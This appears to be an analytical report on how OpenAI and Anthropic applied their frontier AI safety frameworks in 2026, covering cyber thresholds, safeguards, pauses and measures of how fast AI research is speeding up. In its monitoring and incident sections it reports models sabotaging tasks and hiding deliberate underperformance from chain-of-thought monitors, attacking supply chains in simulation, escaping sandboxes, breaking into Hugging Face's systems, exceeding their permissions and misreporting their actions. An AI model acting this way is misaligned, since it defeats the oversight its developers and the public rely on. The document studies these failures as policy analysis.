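OpenAI concluded that Astra met its threshold, which requires "many hardened real-world critical systems". To avoid the designation, it could have argued that one browser and one kernel were not many, and cited Irregular's result as proof that the truly hardened systems had held. OpenAI deserves credit for reading the evidence as it did, especially because tests can miss much of what a model can do, as Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

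However, the designation came so late that it placed little burden on OpenAI. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI announced on the same day that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough.

### Which safeguards OpenAI specified

OpenAI wrote that safeguards for a model with Astra's cyber abilities must "robustly prevent" attackers from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. The safeguards must also quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own, both during development and after release.

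OpenAI protected its internal work on Astra by encrypting checkpoints, isolating the systems that ran it, and monitoring all of the model's tool use. New versions had to pass alignment tests and go through an initial period of restricted access before most staff could use them as programming assistants.

For the public release, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more reliably. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for Sol. Classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity can interrupt a dangerous answer, and accounts that look risky get a stricter version. OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the standard release refuses even to write a proof-of-concept exploit, a small attack that demonstrates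 a flaw. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version completed 2.4 percent of such requests, compared with 92 percent for the Daybreak Blue version.

These protections are serious, but they are what OpenAI did for one model, and the clause calls for a standard. OpenAI's two aims could be the start of one, but the company set no pass marks for them, such as how long a safeguard must withstand expert attackers to count as robust. It also did not list theft of the weights as a separate danger, even though theft is a main reason to stop development and not just release. Some of this may be in the internal Safeguards Report, but OpenAI published only a summary of it. An outsider could not use the published account to judge whether OpenAI's next Critical model meets the same standard.

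OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, recommended accepting the safeguards, and the company's leadership decided that they were sufficient. Under the framework, leadership appoints the panel's members and can make decisions without the panel's advice. A committee of the board can review leadership's decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside companies tested Astra but had no vote on whether the safeguards were sufficient.

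#### Doubts about the second layer

OpenAI relies heavily on reading Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts, to detect harmful actions by the model itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release, disclosed that this method had become less dependable. Astra had more control than Sol over what it wrote in its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could hide that it was deliberately doing badly on a test, and it sometimes carried out sabotage without being caught.

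OpenAI responds that these failures occurred mainly when testers asked for them, and that Astra is less prone than Sol to misbehave. In a simulated cyber test with tempting targets outside the assigned task, Sol pursued them in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. Six days after the release, though, OpenAI amended the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, partly because models may recognise tests.

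By contrast, AISI found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that the target depends on) in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results may be correct, because different tests can give different results. But OpenAI was relying on good alignment to make up for weaker monitoring, and AISI's finding makes that reliance harder to justify.

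The monitor also runs alongside the model, so a harmful action can finish before the monitor can stop it. For some requests that outside developers send directly to the model, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot automatically pause the conversation.

### Did development stop as the clause requires?

OpenAI stopped part of it. The posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September do not mention the clause, so readers have to infer how the company understood it.

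OpenAI's duty to halt arguably never took effect. The clause concerns Critical models, and OpenAI did not designate Astra as one until 1 September, by which time it had specified safeguards and put them in place. Before then, it had paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new security requirements, so on this reading it did more than it had to.

But Astra had its abilities before the designation, since the tests measured a model that OpenAI had already built. OpenAI kept training Astra in August while it was still defining and introducing the security requirements. It also restarted the large run, for future versions of Astra, four days before it told the public what Critical safeguards had to achieve. The clause is unclear on whether "further development" includes successors. If it doesn't, a developer could comply with the halt and still develop the next version under a new name.

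OpenAI was also less cautious than it had been at the High level, where it had treated the model as over the threshold when in doubt. If it had done the same on 7 August, the clause would have stopped all further development of Astra until OpenAI had specified the safeguards.

A complete stop would have kept OpenAI from testing the model to learn how dangerous it was, and from training it further to refuse attacks. Pausing each piece of work until its environment was secure made more sense, and it seems to have served much of the clause's purpose. But the framework did not provide for this. OpenAI improvised a better rule than the one it had written, and nobody outside the company could have known beforehand that it would.

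OpenAI had time to write that rule earlier. Almost sixteen months passed between version 2 and the first doubts about Astra. Six of those months came after OpenAI had begun treating a model as High in cybersecurity, which should have been the signal to define Critical. The company had expected to update its framework before reaching this point, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. Two weeks later, it designated Astra using the threshold from April 2025.

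It also helped that OpenAI could finish the missing safeguards in weeks by building on those it had made for Sol. A programme to protect the weights from states might have taken years. A halt that began only at the Critical threshold would then have been very long or, more likely, OpenAI would not have kept to it.

### Pauses that had other causes

In July and September 2026, OpenAI models got past the restrictions on the environments where the company was training or testing them, and in the July case they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the July incident. News reports often ran these events together with the Critical designation, but they led to separate pauses:

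| What OpenAI held back | Why | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release | Mainly the July incident | Resumed after two weeks, under stricter controls |
| Work on Astra below the new security bar | Possible Critical abilities | Each piece of work resumed once it met the requirements |
| Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | The September incident | Resumed after 11 days |
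| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Poor results on alignment tests | OpenAI cancelled the planned release |

The first two overlap. On 18 August OpenAI gave both the incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported them together. By September OpenAI attributed the two-week pause to the incident alone. Its longer hold on the largest run served both purposes.

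The September incident tested a rule that was about a month old. After the most serious kind of alert, OpenAI's teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Mint reports that the monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. If this was an alert of that kind, staff took too long to respond even though the monitors had worked. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

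OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it tended to behave, not because of any new ability. In tests, it went beyond its permissions without checking first and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, who runs safety systems at OpenAI, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had become less inclined to give up on hard tasks, but Jain described a trade-off between persistence and staying within bounds. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed the decision.

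OpenAI shelved that model and gave up a planned launch, though no published threshold required it to. This is good evidence that the company will sometimes hold a model back. It is weaker evidence about the Critical clause, because OpenAI cancelled a release and the clause is about development.

### The next Critical threshold, in biology

OpenAI has started earlier on biology than it did on cyberattacks. A model becomes Critical there if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole process of making a biological weapon without human help. OpenAI tests for this with four prediction tasks that are safer stand-ins for designing a pathogen. It based the thresholds partly on expert advice, and calls them preliminary. The table gives Astra's best result on each, including results from a version without the usual refusals:

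| Task | Astra's best score | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Predict which altered virus shells will assemble properly | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| Predict how mutations change a human protein's function | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predict which mammals' cells newly studied bat coronaviruses can enter | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Predict how a virus and the bacterial DNA it interacts with will mutate (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

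Astra is below the line on all four, and on the first it did no better than Sol, which scored 0.529. These gaps could work as a buffer if OpenAI treats a rising score as a reason to finish the safeguards. But nobody knows how quickly the scores will rise, so the gaps don't show how much time is left. In cybersecurity, OpenAI went from its first High model to its first Critical one in less than seven months.

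OpenAI has drafted four scenarios of how an attack might unfold and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. It is considering a list of safeguards but has not yet turned it into a published standard. *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November 2026 account of how it protects models from training to release, is organised by stage of development rather than danger level. If a model reaches the Critical level in biology before OpenAI has specified the safeguards, the April 2025 clause requires the company to stop.

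## Anthropic in November 2026: a threshold declared met in advance and releases paused

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated AI research because of what it expected from future models. The day before, it had released a model that it did not consider to have crossed the threshold. OpenAI, by contrast, had designated its model Astra as Critical after its experts watched the model break into a browser and an operating system. On 30 November Dario Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models and postponed training the next one.

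### Two ways to meet the threshold

The threshold in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy covers any field in which very fast research could disrupt international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, because it thinks models are probably strongest there, finds progress easier to assess than in other fields, and expects faster AI research to bring on the other dangers sooner.

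Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also meets the threshold if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, which has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities as a whole to improve at twice the earlier pace, so that one year brings two years of progress.
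- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

The earlier pace is either the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest it has recorded without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. If its models normally gained 10 points a year on some index but once gained 12 a year for three generations, Anthropic would need to see 24 points a year, not 20. Using the higher figure makes the threshold harder to meet, but the word "plausible" makes it easier, because Anthropic doesn't have to prove that AI caused the doubling.

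### Why the threshold can come before the model

Evidence of faster research arrives late because researchers have to find an improvement, train a model with it and test that model before its scores can show the change. If the pace of research doubles in January, the first model to benefit might be finished in April, and Anthropic might need two more, in July and October, to be sure that the trend has changed, nine months after it did. The words "observe or expect" allow Anthropic to declare the threshold met in January, or earlier if it sees the change coming.

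The wording therefore gives Anthropic a kind of safety buffer, and METR calls the threshold an "early warning threshold". But Anthropic did not specify how far ahead it must look or how confident it must be. A doubling expected next month would count, and on a literal reading so would one expected in three years. Its staff can therefore make the declaration early or late and still follow the policy.

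### The record from August to November

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the successive versions of Anthropic's prospectus, the document that a company files before selling shares to the public. The changes came within about two weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Position on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's Risk Report, covering the period to 15 July | Not met; acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" |
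| 26 October | First prospectus | Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | First amendment | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration at the time before |
| 5 November | Two METR reports | Plausibly crossed by 15 July; pace in October about twice the earlier one |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
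| 10 November | Second amendment | Met, on the basis of expectations |

In August Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted "less conviction" than before, because the company's best tests on research tasks had become too easy for its models. Anthropic was fairly confident that causes other than AI had driven the acceleration of 2025, but believed its models had since become a key factor.

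METR had already reviewed the same part of the previous Risk Report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version afterwards (METR, 2026). For the August report, METR could also read the private version. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold.

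METR calculated that the figures in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, so "less than a factor of 2" was accurate by a margin of 1.5 percent. METR nevertheless thought that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A reader told only that the factor was below 2 might have assumed a much lower figure, such as 1.3. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by July.

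### How METR measured the pace

METR's second report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covers October rather than July. METR's researchers worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, including test scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies it works with have given it free access to their models.

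The main public evidence is the trend in Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR plotted that score against time and found that it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods, other benchmarks and some models left out, and almost every version gave a factor of about 2, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves).

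METR's overall judgement was less precise. It thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. Both ranges extend well below and well above the threshold of 2, so the best outside measurement available couldn't show whether Anthropic had met its own test.

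Much of the evidence came from models the public had never used. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR referred to them as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5, another of its models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer unreleased models. Outsiders who track only released models will see an acceleration late.

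#### How much of it is due to AI

METR estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration, but called this figure very uncertain. If it is right, Anthropic's pace without AI help would be about 1.2 times its earlier pace, instead of 1.9 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted.

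The acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. This timing is weak evidence that AI caused the acceleration, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. The growing use of Claude since then is better evidence. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from start to finish under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

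Staff reported much larger gains in informal polls, where users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the whole company would not speed up twelvefold. If AI made half the work on a project 12 times faster and left the other half unchanged, the project would take 54 percent of the original time, or go about 1.8 times as fast.

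#### Objections to the estimate

Rodriguez considers the philosopher Toby Ord's criticism the strongest. Anthropic's Mythos models came from a much larger training run, and Ord argues that such runs usually bring a single jump in ability. A line drawn through a jump looks steeper even if progress is equally fast before and after it. Allowing for this, Ord reads the scores as an acceleration of about 1.4. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic had not redacted.

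The acceleration also looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with its rivals' models. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on the result but was convinced after checking it against public data.

METR itself cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. It also noted that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. The second point matters because the policy requires Anthropic to compare its pace with the fastest sustained one. If that fastest pace was 20 percent above METR's baseline, 1.9 falls to about 1.6, well short of a doubling.

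Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose only that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it.

Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That danger is real, but Anthropic could still show the evidence to someone able to keep it confidential. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* calls for Congress to demand the full report.

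#### What a doubling does to a buffer

In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year. At 1.9 times that pace, it would grow about 65-fold in a year (9 to the power of 1.9), and a sixfold buffer would last little more than half as long. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and has since said he was seriously wrong. A developer who planned for the top of his range would have allowed for 17-fold growth.

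### A declaration in a prospectus

Anthropic wrote in the filing of 10 November that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the expected acceleration. METR could not discuss some of the material, including forecasts for future models.

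The declaration and the Mythos 5.2 system card don't contradict each other, since the card concerns one model and the declaration concerns the company's direction. But thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, objects that after METR's report Anthropic had no basis for confidence about the model. He points out that METR's estimate applied to Model 4, while Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3, but considers the two reasonably close in ability. The test measures how fast a company is progressing, and several models contribute to that at once, so there may be no clear answer to whether any one of them has crossed the threshold.

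Anthropic's reasons for the timing of its declaration are uncertain. Companies can be sued for misleading investors, which is a reason to disclose a risk early. Investors might also welcome the news. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the October filing as a business plan built on AI that improves AI, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals.

### What the declaration requires

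Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It will keep centralised logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. This is part of the close monitoring planned in its policy for this point.

Anthropic had not finished its preparations, and the general security upgrade was not due until 1 July 2027. The early declaration will therefore have served as a buffer only if the models the company expected arrive after that date.

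The declaration probably did not oblige Anthropic to delay anything. Anthropic's promise to delay depends on clear evidence that no competitor is close, and its chief executive says the leading American companies are only a few months apart.

### What Amodei disclosed on 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The reasons and conditions below come from three news reports: *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), and a CNN story carried by Scripps News.

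| Step | Reported reason | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause general release of new frontier models | Let safety and security measures keep up with development | No date or condition reported |
| Delay full internal deployment of one frontier model | No separate reason reported | No date or condition reported |
| Move pretraining of the next model from November to January | Protect model weights and improve alignment | Enough progress on safety and security by January; otherwise a longer delay |
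| Wait 14 days before a new frontier model helps improve its successors | Keep self-improvement from accelerating out of control | Experimental; Anthropic may lengthen the wait |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic used the delay of at least six weeks to move technical staff to security, monitoring and alignment, and to set up computing systems that protect model weights better. Amodei said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This suggests that there was a lot to fix, though the number is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were.

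He also said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the training delay. None of the three news reports attributes the steps to the threshold declaration. The acceleration was part of the background, since McCandlish had promised on 5 November "new steps" on safety and security "as AI keeps improving quickly", but this does not show that the declaration caused the pause.

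Anthropic also had good reason to check its existing safeguards. In the August Risk Report, it disclosed that its biological weapons classifiers had not run on some traffic for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the gap, which began when Anthropic first deployed models with those safeguards. More time before the next release gives staff a chance to look for other mistakes, though time alone would not have prevented this one.

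### What each step can achieve

The release pause limits misuse by the public but does little about the acceleration, which comes from Anthropic's use of its models inside the company. Customers had not gone without new models for long, since Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 to the public and Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations on 9 November. The delays to internal deployment and pretraining address the danger more directly, because they hold back the models that staff would use and thieves would most want to steal.

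Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, but the delay is modest compared with the acceleration. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks and worked at twice the old pace for the rest of the year, it would still make almost 1.8 years of progress at the old pace. The delay stopped only pretraining, so it slowed progress less than this calculation assumes.

The 14-day wait sets research back even less. If a new model lets researchers work 20 percent faster than their current one, the work they do in 14 days with the current model would take about 11.7 days with the new one, so they lose a little over two days. By the same calculation, they would lose 10 to 15 days in the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei recommends.

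A waiting period matters more if self-improvement becomes very fast. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds a year in which one model helps build the next. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 90-day wait four. The 14-day wait rules out only extremely fast self-improvement. The 60- and 90-day waits would probably affect ordinary development, because Models 2, 3 and 4 finished training roughly one to two months apart.

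Two weeks also give staff time to test a model before it works on its successor. Whether that is enough time depends on how much staff can learn from the tests. Mythos 5.2 did well in a deliberately weakened sandbox, using credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. But Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict.

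### Voluntary steps and proposed laws

Amodei wants federal legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. The risk assessments would cover models that companies use only internally, and government agencies or outside organisations would carry out mandatory tests. He wants the law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas.

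The proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is at least four times as long as the 14 days Anthropic adopted. The Straits Times presents the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei has a reasonable defence, because a law would make every American developer wait, while a company that waited 90 days alone could lose most of a few months' lead. But this defence doesn't explain why Anthropic chose 14 days rather than, say, 30.

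He still considers stopping or pausing AI development altogether "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He hopes instead for a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy good practices to compete for staff and customers. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

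There is some support for this. In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, and the White House accord later called for similar steps across the industry. The evaluators have begun work at Anthropic and could check whether it observes the 14-day wait. Developers have done less to act on calls for a slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call for one, according to The Indian Express, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed it. Google still announced Gemini 4 Carbon within weeks of launching Argon, and Anthropic itself released Fable 5.2.

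Anthropic took the November steps voluntarily and hopes to "formalize" them over time. Until it does, it can shorten the wait or resume releases without amending its policy. It also decides which models advance the frontier and are therefore subject to the wait.

Anthropic's finances will make a long delay harder. Its shares began trading on 19 November and fell below the $83 offer price within days before recovering. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. In 2023 it had promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause. It can still sell its existing models during the current pause, but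 in January Anthropic itself will judge whether its safety work is good enough to resume training, even though it owes those payments.
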